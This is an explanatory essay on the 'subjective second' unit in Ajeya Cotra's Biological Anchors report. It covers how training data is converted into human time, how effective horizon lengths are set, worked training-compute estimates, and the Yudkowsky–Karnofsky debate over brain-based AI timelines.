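# Subjective seconds in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report: measuring AI training data in human time

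## What a subjective second is and why Cotra needed it

A subjective second is the time an AI model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. The unit expresses amounts of data in human time. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses it to apply estimates about the human brain to neural networks, and then to forecast when very powerful AI might arrive. The word "subjective" does not imply that the model experiences anything.

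Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on reducing risks from AI. The "TAI" in her title is transformative AI, meaning AI with about as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she described this as a tenfold speed-up in growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She asks in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train a single transformative model, one whose copies, running everywhere, would have that kind of impact. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive.

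The report is a draft, more than 200 pages long with its appendices. Its third part is dated July 2020 and carries a notice that the work is in progress and does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Cotra released the draft that September and described its estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She told Filan that the model's estimate of the computation needed for a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The single figures below are the middles of distributions like that.

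### Some terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. In one forward pass, an image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label, while a language model takes in some text and outputs the next token, usually a word or part of one. Training means running the network on a lot of data and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs.

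A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measure its speed. The numbers get large, so people in this field write 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier, ResNet-152, which uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Older forecasts, notably those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, emphasized when hardware would match the brain. In the Filan interview, Cotra criticizes that tradition for underestimating the effort of finding the right program once you have a computer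 able to run it. Machine learning finds the program through training, so she needed to estimate how much computation training would take. That depends on how much computation the model does per unit of data and how many units of data it has to go through.

Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual summary of the report in 2022, notes that computation is easy to measure but data has no standard unit. Cotra addresses this by measuring data in subjective seconds.

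### The definition, with Cotra's reading example

In Cotra's example, a typical person reads about 3 to 4 words of non-technical text per second, so one subjective second for a language model is however long the model takes to process 3 to 4 words. That might be a millisecond on fast hardware or a minute on slow hardware. Because the number of words is the same in either case, the unit can measure data even though it is defined as a length of time.

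The quantity Cotra actually plugs into her calculations is FLOP per subjective second:

FLOP per subjective second = (FLOP per clock second) ÷ (subjective seconds per clock second)

Suppose a model runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the human brain and processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second. It gets through 1,000 subjective seconds in each second of clock time, so it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does. The last two rows of this table extend Cotra's example to show the effect of dividing FLOP/s by subjective seconds per second.

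| | FLOP/s (brain = 1) | Words per second | Subjective seconds per clock second | FLOP per subjective second (brain = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reading | 1 | 3–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cotra's example | 1,000 | 3,000–4,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| The same model, slowed tenfold | 100 | 300–400 | 100 | 1 |
| A heavier model on the first model's hardware | 1,000 | 30–40 | 10 | 100 |

Slowing the model down lowers its FLOP/s but doesn't change the last column. The heavier model has the same FLOP/s as Cotra's but uses a hundred times as much computation per word.

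### Why clock time and token counts won't do

A brain runs at one speed, so for a person, a second on the clock is also a second's worth of human-paced data, and FLOP/s is enough to describe how much computation the brain does on its data. Models have no natural speed, because, as Cotra points out in a footnote, researchers can often choose how many forward passes to run per second, whereas the parameter count and the FLOP per pass are properties of the network. Her argument relies on researchers' freedom to choose the speed. In one training run she imagines, a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before getting any human feedback, and those years might take only a few hours on the clock. Comparing that model's FLOP/s with a brain's would mostly show how fast someone had chosen to run the model.

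Counting tokens removes the speed problem, but only for text. An agent that plays StarCraft takes in game states, and a vision network takes in pictures. We have no obvious way to convert tokens into game states, or either of them into whatever a brain takes in. Human time provides a common unit, because you can ask how long a person would need to read a given amount of text or play a given amount of a game. But every conversion then depends on an assumption about human pace.

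Cotra allows for a model to make anywhere from a tenth of a forward pass to ten passes per subjective second, so the common gloss that one pass equals one second of human thought is wrong. In his otherwise careful summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah puts a transformative model at about 1e16 FLOP per second and later, in the final calculation, at about 1e16 FLOP per forward pass. Those figures agree only if the model makes exactly one pass per subjective second.

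A subjective second is defined by an amount of data, and the number of passes needed to process that data depends on the model. A language model that processes one token per pass would need 3 or 4 passes for a subjective second of reading if every token were a whole word, and more if some tokens were only pieces of words. With whole-word tokens, a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would use roughly 3e15 FLOP per pass. Counting each pass as a subjective second would overstate the model's training data at least threefold.

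### From the brain to a transformative model

Cotra starts her estimate of FLOP per subjective second with the brain. Her central estimate of the brain's computation is about 1e15 FLOP/s, based on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who summarised his argument in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times per second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with 1e15 in the middle.

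The usual objection, as Cotra described it to Filan, is that this is far too simple for an organ so mysterious, and that there must be more computation hidden somewhere. She replied that there are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so the computation inside a neuron would have to be more than a thousand times that of a synapse before it dominated the total. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered other candidates, such as chemical signals and non-neuronal cells. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance of needing more than 1e21 at less than 10%.

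His evidence doesn't all support the same estimate. Scaling up the neural networks that predict the retina's output to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. He gives this range little weight because he is unsure both of the retina figures and of how to scale them. He also says the science is far from settled.

Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is a budget that would probably suffice for the brain's tasks given the right software, which might be very hard to make. He does not present it as the single FLOP/s equivalent of the brain. He compares the problem to wondering whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge took 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but you have learned little about the minimum.

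The Alignment Newsletter argues against also using the brain's figure of 1e15 for a transformative model. If you had done this exercise in 1980, you would have estimated the same figure for the brain and used it for the model, as if algorithms had not improved at all between 1980 and 2020. The brain figure has to be adjusted for how good machine learning is at the time, and Cotra's adjustment is for 2020.

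She described it to Filan as two corrections that pull in opposite directions. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones, so multiply by about 100. A transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, so divide by about 10. The net effect is a factor of ten, which takes 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain to about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for the model. (The change of units is harmless, since a brain's clock seconds are already subjective seconds.)

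The evidence for the first correction is a set of comparisons between technology and nature. According to the newsletter, Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, found that human-made artefacts are typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude worse than natural ones on energy use. The third part of Cotra's report gives a range of roughly 1 to 3. Eyes have better resolution than cameras and cost less to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are much more expensive to manufacture, so the comparison depends heavily on the metric.

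Cotra also compared existing models with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she informally judged it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. The second correction is also a subjective guess, based on the argument that evolution had to equip us with many skills for ancestral life that a virtual assistant wouldn't need.

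So the factor of ten is a considered hunch, and Cotra allows for this by adding two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation as well as raising the median by one. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, abergal, would have widened the standard deviation further, to 3 to 5 orders of magnitude, because the brain is so much more interconnected than the average 2020 network. Another thought that comparing brains with deep learning models along any axis tells you very little, because they run different types of algorithm.

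Carlsmith's estimate holds up reasonably well against this objection because it does not assume that brains and computers work alike. The step from the brain to a trained network is more vulnerable. It assumes that the two get broadly comparable results from comparable amounts of computation, and a bee and a StarCraft bot are weak evidence for that. An error in this step also grows in the final answer, because larger models need more training data. Cotra estimates that each tenfold increase in FLOP per subjective second raises the total training computation about a hundredfold.

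### The six anchors

Cotra does not commit to one route from biology to a training bill. She sets out six hypotheses, or "anchors":

- **Lifetime:** the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32.
- **Short-horizon neural network:** a network at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, with as many parameters as 2020 designs would have at that scale, and quick feedback during training.
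- **Medium-horizon neural network:** the same network, with feedback after longer stretches of data.
- **Long-horizon neural network:** the same again, with stretches of up to about 32 subjective years.
- **Genome:** the same FLOP per subjective second, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8.
- **Evolution:** the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

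The lifetime and evolution anchors don't require the subjective second because they estimate total training computation without using model size. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds to get 1e24 FLOP, then raises the total by about three orders of magnitude because current training is much less efficient than a child's learning. For the evolution anchor, she multiplies about 1e25 FLOP/s, across all the animals alive at a given time, by 1e16 seconds to get 1e41 FLOP.

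The three neural network anchors and the genome anchor all use the subjective second, and Cotra assigns the four a combined 75% of her probability. All four start from 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and require knowing how many subjective seconds of data training would take.

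## Converting training data into subjective seconds

To convert a training set into subjective seconds, pick something people do with the same kind of data, find out how fast they do it, and divide:

subjective seconds = amount of data ÷ amount a person handles per second

The training data and the human reading rate must use the same unit, so a count of tokens needs a rate in tokens per second. Dividing the count by the rate gives subjective seconds, and dividing those by 3.16e7 gives years. These are years of nonstop reading, so someone who read for eight hours a day would need three times as many.

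### GPT-3 and two game-playing systems

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The matching human activity is reading, at about 3 tokens a second:

300 billion tokens ÷ 3 tokens per second = 1e11 subjective seconds, or about 3,200 years

That is 100 lifetimes of 32 years, spent doing nothing but read. Cotra rounds the figure to 3,000 years.

Game data is easier to convert because an hour of play is also an hour for a person, so nobody has to guess a rate. Cotra puts AlphaStar, the StarCraft system, at 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team battle game Dota, at 7,000. By this measure, AlphaStar had over a hundred times as much experience as GPT-3.

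### Models from 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At 3 tokens a second, that is 1.1e13 subjective seconds, about 350,000 years or 11,000 lifetimes. Six years after GPT-3, a language model had been trained on nearly as many subjective seconds of data as AlphaStar.

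Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on slightly more data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of over 30 trillion tokens, a second of about 5 trillion and a last one of hundreds of billions. This is consistent with the total of 36 trillion listed in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of training sets, and comes to about 380,000 years. All these counts cover only pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens therefore exclude its model's later reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

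Token counts from different developers aren't quite comparable, because their tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) can differ. The model Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, as counted by its own tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compared, partly because some of Motif's tokens span several words. At 3 tokens a second, the first count gives 130,000 years and the second 160,000, so it is safer to convert tokens to words first.

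### How much the choice of activity matters

A common rule of thumb is that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, which makes GPT-3's data 225 billion words. Cotra gives average speeds for reading, conversation and typing, and each produces a different answer:

| Activity | Words per second | GPT-3 (years) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | 1,800 | 200,000 |
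| Speaking | 2.5 | 2,900 | 310,000 |
| Typing | 1 | 7,100 | 780,000 |

The reading figure for GPT-3 is well below Cotra's 3,000 years because her figure in effect counts every token as a whole word. Reading speed also varies with the text. Qwen3's second training stage leaned towards science, mathematics and code, which few people read at four words a second, so the reading row is probably too low for recent models.

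Reading speed seems the best match for pre-training, since the model takes in text that somebody else wrote. You could also argue for typing speed, because the model predicts each next token. The two speeds differ by a factor of four, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in Cotra's forecast.

The choice of rate doesn't change the total computation for a model that already exists. Counting GPT-3's data at typing speed instead of reading speed gives four times as many subjective seconds, each with a quarter of the computation. The choice matters when someone fixes the computation per subjective second in advance, as Cotra does using the brain, because the rate then determines how many words the model processes for that computation.

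Images are harder to convert into subjective seconds. One approach is to divide the number of bits in an image by the number of bits a person processes per second, but the result depends on which rate is used. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on fast-reacting AI, cites estimates that a person's senses take in about 1e9 bits per second while conscious perception handles about 10. A one-megabyte photograph contains 8 million bits. Processing it would take 8 milliseconds at the sensory rate and about nine days at the conscious rate, neither of which is a realistic time to spend looking at a photograph.

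For images, it makes more sense to start from the model's task. If the model has to label photographs, the comparison is with a person labelling them, and at one a second, a million photographs take 12 days. A model that has to produce pictures is compared with someone drawing them, which would take 114 years for a million pictures at an hour each. Here the choice of activity changes the answer by a factor of 3,600, so anyone quoting a figure for image data should say which activity they assumed. Video is simpler because, like a game, it has a running time.

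Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and it isn't obvious how fast a person would think through the same text. The blog post *The Window is One Work Week* uses the speed of speech, 150 words a minute, to estimate the speed of inner monologue. Counting each token as a word, it converts 200,000 tokens into about 20 hours. At three-quarters of a word per token, the same text would take 17 hours at speaking speed or 42 hours at typing speed.

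You could instead time people on the problems the model is solving. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a study of what models can solve without writing out their reasoning, rates each question by how long people take with a calculator, paper and pencil, and by the fewest tokens of reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to get it right. Dividing tokens by human time would give a rate for each question. But a long-winded model would then seem to think faster than a concise one, because it uses more tokens on the same question. Solving time measures the length of the task, while Cotra's unit measures data, so speaking speed is the better choice even though it's a guess about the speed of inner monologue.

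### Forward passes per subjective second

Cotra uses her range of 0.1 to 10 forward passes per subjective second to work out how many parameters a model with a given amount of computation would have.

The low end of the range comes from how often synapses fire, about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If parameters are roughly like synapses, each parameter should be used about that often. An ordinary network uses all its parameters in every pass, so this means 0.1 to 2 passes a second. Language suggests a few passes a second, at one token per pass. The high end comes from human reaction times, which average about 250 milliseconds and get close to 100 for fighter pilots and competitive gamers. If each pass produces one action, matching these times takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

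These estimates hardly overlap, so the full range is more like three separate guesses than one guess with error bars. Only the synapse comparison supports anything below one pass a second, and it works less well for current designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%. At 3 tokens a second, it uses the average parameter about once every 11 seconds. To use its parameters as often as the brain uses its synapses, the model would need roughly 3 to 65 passes a second. Cotra knew of such models in 2020 but based her ratio of computation to parameters on more conventional ones.

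The range describes a model running at human pace. Cotra expects researchers to need thousands of passes a second for training that gives feedback only every few subjective years. Pre-training already runs far faster than human pace. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 350,000 subjective years took three months, the hardware as a whole processed text over a million times faster than a human reader.

### The same data doesn't teach the same amount

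Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play and OpenAI Five on 7,000. Cotra notes that GPT-3 had seen many times more information about almost any topic than any person, but was still much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs. Later models are far more useful, but they were also trained on a hundred times more data.

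Cotra thinks neural networks need more data than people because the standard training method adjusts their parameters in the same mechanical way after every piece of data, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies and change their mind about the right things. She also suspects that hundreds of millions of generations of evolution made animals good at learning, which gives a newborn a large head start over an untrained network.

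*How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a rough personal estimate, calculates that a wordy office worker's day contains at most 381,000 tokens, including inner dialogue. That is about 4 billion over 30 years, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on around 8,000 times as many. But people also see, hear and touch things. At 1e9 bits a second, a 32-year-old's senses have taken in about 1e18 bits, which is about 1,500 times as many as DeepSeek's training text contains, even at a generous 20 bits per token.

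So people need more data than AI systems if we count raw bits. I don't think this count is very informative, because most sensory data is repetitive, and people who can't see or can't hear still learn a language and grow up to do skilled work. The game comparison partly avoids this problem because people and AI systems play the same game, although the people already know a lot about the world when they start.

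Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on people and models learning equally well from a subjective second. For her neural network anchors, she estimates how much data a model needs from how data requirements grow with size in existing networks. Only her lifetime anchor is based on the amount of experience a person gets.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the comparison with the brain fails at an earlier point. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary arguments with forecasters, from Hans Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. His complaint about all of them is that "the resource gets consumed differently".

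Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. That inference is clearly silly because we know that brains and chips use electricity in very different ways. We don't know how the brain uses its computation, or how the first human-level AI will use its own. He argues that our ignorance of both doesn't make them related, and that if we learned the details, we would find the comparison just as hopeless as the one about watts.

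He adds that such estimates should err on the high side, because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and people will find more efficient methods than the one the forecaster had in mind. He doesn't expect anyone to get to human-level AI by running Cotra's procedure on a brain-sized network.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he says that AI almost certainly won't develop the way the model assumes, and that the model omits factors that are bound to matter. He uses the model to decide which dates would surprise him. He reasons that by 2060 the enormous training runs in Cotra's report should be affordable, and researchers will have had 40 years to find something better. He therefore puts a 50% chance on transformative AI by then, and would struggle to understand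 an estimate below 25% or above 75%.

His direct answer, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), applies this to the objection. If an expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable in a given year, people will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by about then. The estimate is a "soft upper bound", so finding cheaper methods doesn't count against it.

Karnofsky says he would be interested in a forecast based on the 20 watts if AI improved steadily as it used more power, leaving aside waste, if it showed insect-like abilities at about the power level of an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. One commenter replied that evolution and human research search for intelligence in such different ways that the resources one uses may be no guide to what the other needs. Karnofsky answered that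 even when two processes are very different, it can be a fair guess that the second will need no more computation than the first.

GPT-3's training text would take a person thousands of years to read however the brain works, so none of this affects the conversions. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the 1e16 FLOP that Cotra assigns to each subjective second. I think Karnofsky's reply to that objection is good enough for an upper bound, provided that the compute-heavy route would work.

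Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He was wrong, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro still uses the Transformer, the basic design behind GPT-3, and beats OpenAI's much later GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks. But he was right that the methods would change. He gave mixture of experts as an example of a technique that might make training cheaper. He didn't expect it to succeed, but DeepSeek now uses it.

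The reply is less helpful to anyone who wants a most likely date. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Cotra says she weighed reasons to think her results too late against reasons to think them too early, and reads them as "a rough central estimate". Her median was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) says the report got a great deal right, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible now that most estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

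## Setting the horizon length and calculating training compute

Cotra has to predict how much training data a model that nobody has built would need. She multiplies the number of data points the model learns from by the length of each one in subjective seconds. She calls this length the effective horizon length. It is her biggest source of uncertainty, and in 2020 she considered any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

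### What an effective horizon is

The effective horizon length is the average amount of data the model must process before you can tell, with a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change to its parameters made the model better or worse. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces Cotra's definition and her list of things that lengthen a horizon.

A language model that predicts text gets feedback at every token, because the text contains the right answer. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* gives the example of a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. Feedback on other tasks takes much longer. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts balancing a pole on your hand, where feedback comes in under a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. These times differ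 by up to eight orders of magnitude.

Horizons are longer when feedback is sparse, as in a game where the only feedback is who won at the end. They are also longer when feedback is noisy or biased, because detecting a small improvement then takes more data, and when an action's consequences are delayed or depend on luck. Rare but important inputs have the same effect. For example, a driving system might cover a huge distance before it encounters an emergency that exposes a bad change. Cotra expects reinforcement learning to have longer horizons than text prediction, though horizons vary a lot within both.

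An effective horizon is a property of a training problem and differs from the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a trained AI can complete.

### The formula and its units

Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing networks, and K × P^α gives the number of data points. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The units cancel:

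(FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (data points) = FLOP

When α is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points. It normally also has ten times the F, so total training compute rises 63-fold, which Cotra rounds to a hundredfold.

One reader of the draft was confused because H seemed to have three different units. Cotra defines it as an amount of data and states it in subjective seconds, but the formula requires subjective seconds per sample. The reader also called the step from data to seconds a "leap of faith".

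The last two units are equivalent because H is the length of one data point, which can be stated either as a length or as a length per data point. Converting data to seconds depends on the pace of a human doing some chosen activity, so any doubt about that choice also applies to H.

The definition of effective horizon length involves small changes to the model because training proceeds by small changes, and each one needs some evidence about whether it helps. One effective horizon is enough data to supply that evidence, so it makes sense to count data in horizons.

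The definition of horizon length, H, doesn't fix the level of confidence, and H has to account for every difference between tasks because K and α are the same for all of them. Epoch's researcher tentatively concluded that nobody can use horizon length in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, partly because it is hard to measure. Even world-class teams seem to have got some of the exponents in their scaling laws wrong.

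### The central case

F is about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, based on the adjusted brain estimate. Cotra estimates the parameter count, P, from the fact that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. At 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second, that is 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so a model with this F would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She expects researchers to aim for the lower part of this range, since models with fewer parameters need less training data. She chooses about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

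The number of data points is then 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14, which is roughly two per parameter. The table shows this total multiplied by F and by the middle horizon of each of Cotra's three bands.

| Band | Range of H | Middle H | Calculated FLOP | Cotra's median FLOP | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 | 30% |
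| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 | 15% |

Cotra calculates her medians from full probability distributions for the inputs, so a calculation with single values only approximates them. Here it overestimates them by a factor of about 20 in the short-horizon band and 2 in the long-horizon band.

Cotra's report gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long band. This looks like a slip, because a band three orders of magnitude wide with a median of one year has to start at 1.7 weeks, as it does in Epoch AI's summary. But the summary also swaps the short and long weights, to 15% and 20%, and gives different medians (1e32, 3e34 and 1e37). The table follows Cotra's report.

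Even in the short-horizon case, 6.5e14 data points at 32 seconds each come to about 660 million subjective years, nearly 2,000 times the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training data.

Cotra gave the medium band the most weight because she thought researchers could probably shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, but was less sure they could shorten it by five or six. She treated the long band as a cautious default and thought there was about an 80% chance that that much computation or less would be enough.

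The genome anchor uses the same formula with horizons of 1 to 32 years. It has only 7.5e8 parameters, so it needs about 2e10 data points. Its median is 3e33 FLOP, less than the medium band, even though each data point lasts for years.

### Where the conversion rate matters

For an existing model, the conversion rate makes no difference to the training compute, because a rate that doubles F also halves H.

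This no longer works once the brain has fixed F. If the model makes fewer passes per subjective second, each pass can use more computation, which means more parameters and therefore more data:

P = F ÷ (FLOP per parameter per pass × passes per subjective second)

Reducing the passes per subjective second from 10 to 0.1 raises P a hundredfold. The number of data points rises by a factor of 100^0.8, or about 40, and so does the training compute.

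That assumes H stays the same in subjective seconds. If you had set H as a number of passes instead, perhaps because feedback arrives after every token, each data point would also last a hundred times longer and the total would go up 4,000-fold. It helps to decide which one to hold fixed before changing the rate. Either way, H matters more than the rate, since the three bands together span nine orders of magnitude.

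### The case for long horizons

Cotra thinks a single model with a transformative impact would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. If it took over a wide range of jobs, it would need to learn while working. If it sped up research more than tenfold, it would have to master new ideas with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up.

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, is far less efficient than that and hasn't improved dramatically over decades of use. Cotra therefore expects researchers to rely on meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning.

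To tell whether a small change has made a model a better learner, you have to watch it learn something. Cotra bases her estimate of how long this takes on the evolution of learning in animals, whose generations typically lasted months or years. She uses that generation length as a "naive" default for the horizon of meta-learning.

The analogy is fairly loose. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, which depend on much besides learning, whereas researchers can test learning directly. Cotra similarly says of the evolution anchor that researchers could design much cleaner tests than the natural environment provided. Generation times are a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, but they don't show that a shorter test would fail.

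Cotra imagines one version of long-horizon training in which copies of an agent compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, with each episode lasting several subjective years.

### The video-game example

By 2020, meta-learning had achieved only limited success. Cotra suggested that this was because the models were too small and the horizons too short. She tested this explanation by estimating the compute needed to train a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person.

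People need a few hours to get good at a new game, so Cotra set the horizon length, H, at one subjective hour. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and chose 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and at least 3e9 parameters. She estimated that training would take 2e25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on something with so little commercial value.

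Anyone who checks the sum as printed will get a different answer. It has 1e11 where the number of parameters belongs, which gives 4e26 FLOP and a bill of nearly $4 billion. With 3e9 parameters, the number she states in the text, it comes to 2.3e25:

3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2.3e25 FLOP

Cotra also used the mouse example to argue against the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as big as a human's, so she assumed 7.5e8 parameters and one hour-long data point per parameter. Training would then have cost only $2 million to $3 million, and she thought that at that price somebody would already have succeeded.

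### Why the horizon might be shorter

A lot of useful work doesn't need long horizons. Cotra thought short-horizon training could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the valuable work people do. For example, a customer service call lasts a few minutes, and much of what a model has to learn to handle one is how to write sensible English, which has a horizon closer to one token.

For harder tasks, people can give feedback before the consequences of an action appear. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth, so the children don't have to get cavities to learn the habit. Similarly, a model can learn from raters who know which actions tend to lead to good results, or by imitating experts.

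Researchers can also break a long problem into short ones. Deciding whether to sell a company, for example, takes many small steps of reasoning. A model could learn these steps, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train on that decision until it can make similar ones directly. DeepMind used essentially this idea for AlphaZero, its system for playing board games.

Skills sometimes carry over from short problems to long ones. A large model trained on increasingly long sums would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and then solve longer sums than any in its training data.

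The part of a task that does take a long time may also be simple. Cotra imagines an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and also to discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If walking takes a million one-step data points and the direction takes ten long ones, the average is:

(1,000,000 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000,010 ≈ 1.1 steps

Cotra's real-world example is OpenAI Five. She estimates that a game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but the system played well with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

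Sometimes the agent acts briefly and then waits while the world runs for a long time. Most of the horizon then needs little computation, because simulating the world usually takes less computation than running the agent.

Cotra expected these techniques to take years to develop, so she found horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She said a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. Anyone reusing her 2020 weights now should probably shift them the same way.

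Epoch's researcher also leans towards shorter horizons, because methods such as language-model pre-training have already turned many long problems into short ones. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback well before the company succeeds or fails. Using the job's full horizon for all the training data would therefore overestimate the compute. The researcher suggested dividing training into phases and estimating the compute for each with its own horizon, but hadn't tested this.

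### Averaging over a mixture of horizons

Most training involves skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly and strategy over a whole game. A novelist must get the grammar right in every sentence and keep the characters consistent for hundreds of pages. H in the formula is the average horizon length over all the data points.

Some of the people Cotra talked to thought that nearly all the training compute would go to predicting what comes next, with little more needed for other skills. Others thought that a meaningful share of the data points, say 1% or 10%, would have to be long. These would then largely determine the average length. If 1% of all data points last a year, the average is at least three and a half days, however short the rest are.

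She also built a simple model in between, with ten horizons from 1 second to 1 billion seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction q of the data points goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. Assigning all the remaining data points to the longest horizon reproduces her results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows use the same method.

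| q | Share of data points lasting 32 years | Effective horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Moving q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the training compute by a factor of 150,000. Even at q = 0.8, where four out of five data points last one second, the one in 2 million that lasts 32 years contributes more than half of the average length. The compute estimate therefore depends mostly on how many extremely long examples a model needs, and nobody had good evidence about that in 2020. Cotra began her investigation leaning towards long data points dominating, and ended it very uncertain. She thought differing intuitions about this were an important reason people disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

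### A simpler version with 20 tokens per parameter

Later estimates often replace K × P^α with the rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind published in 2022. An Open Philanthropy employee uses this rule in *before smart ai there will be many mediocre or specialized*, a post about how many copies of an AI its developer could run after training it.

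Running a model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. Cotra's formula has no separate factor for this. With 20P tokens of data:

training FLOP = 3 × 2P × 20P × H = 120 × P² × H

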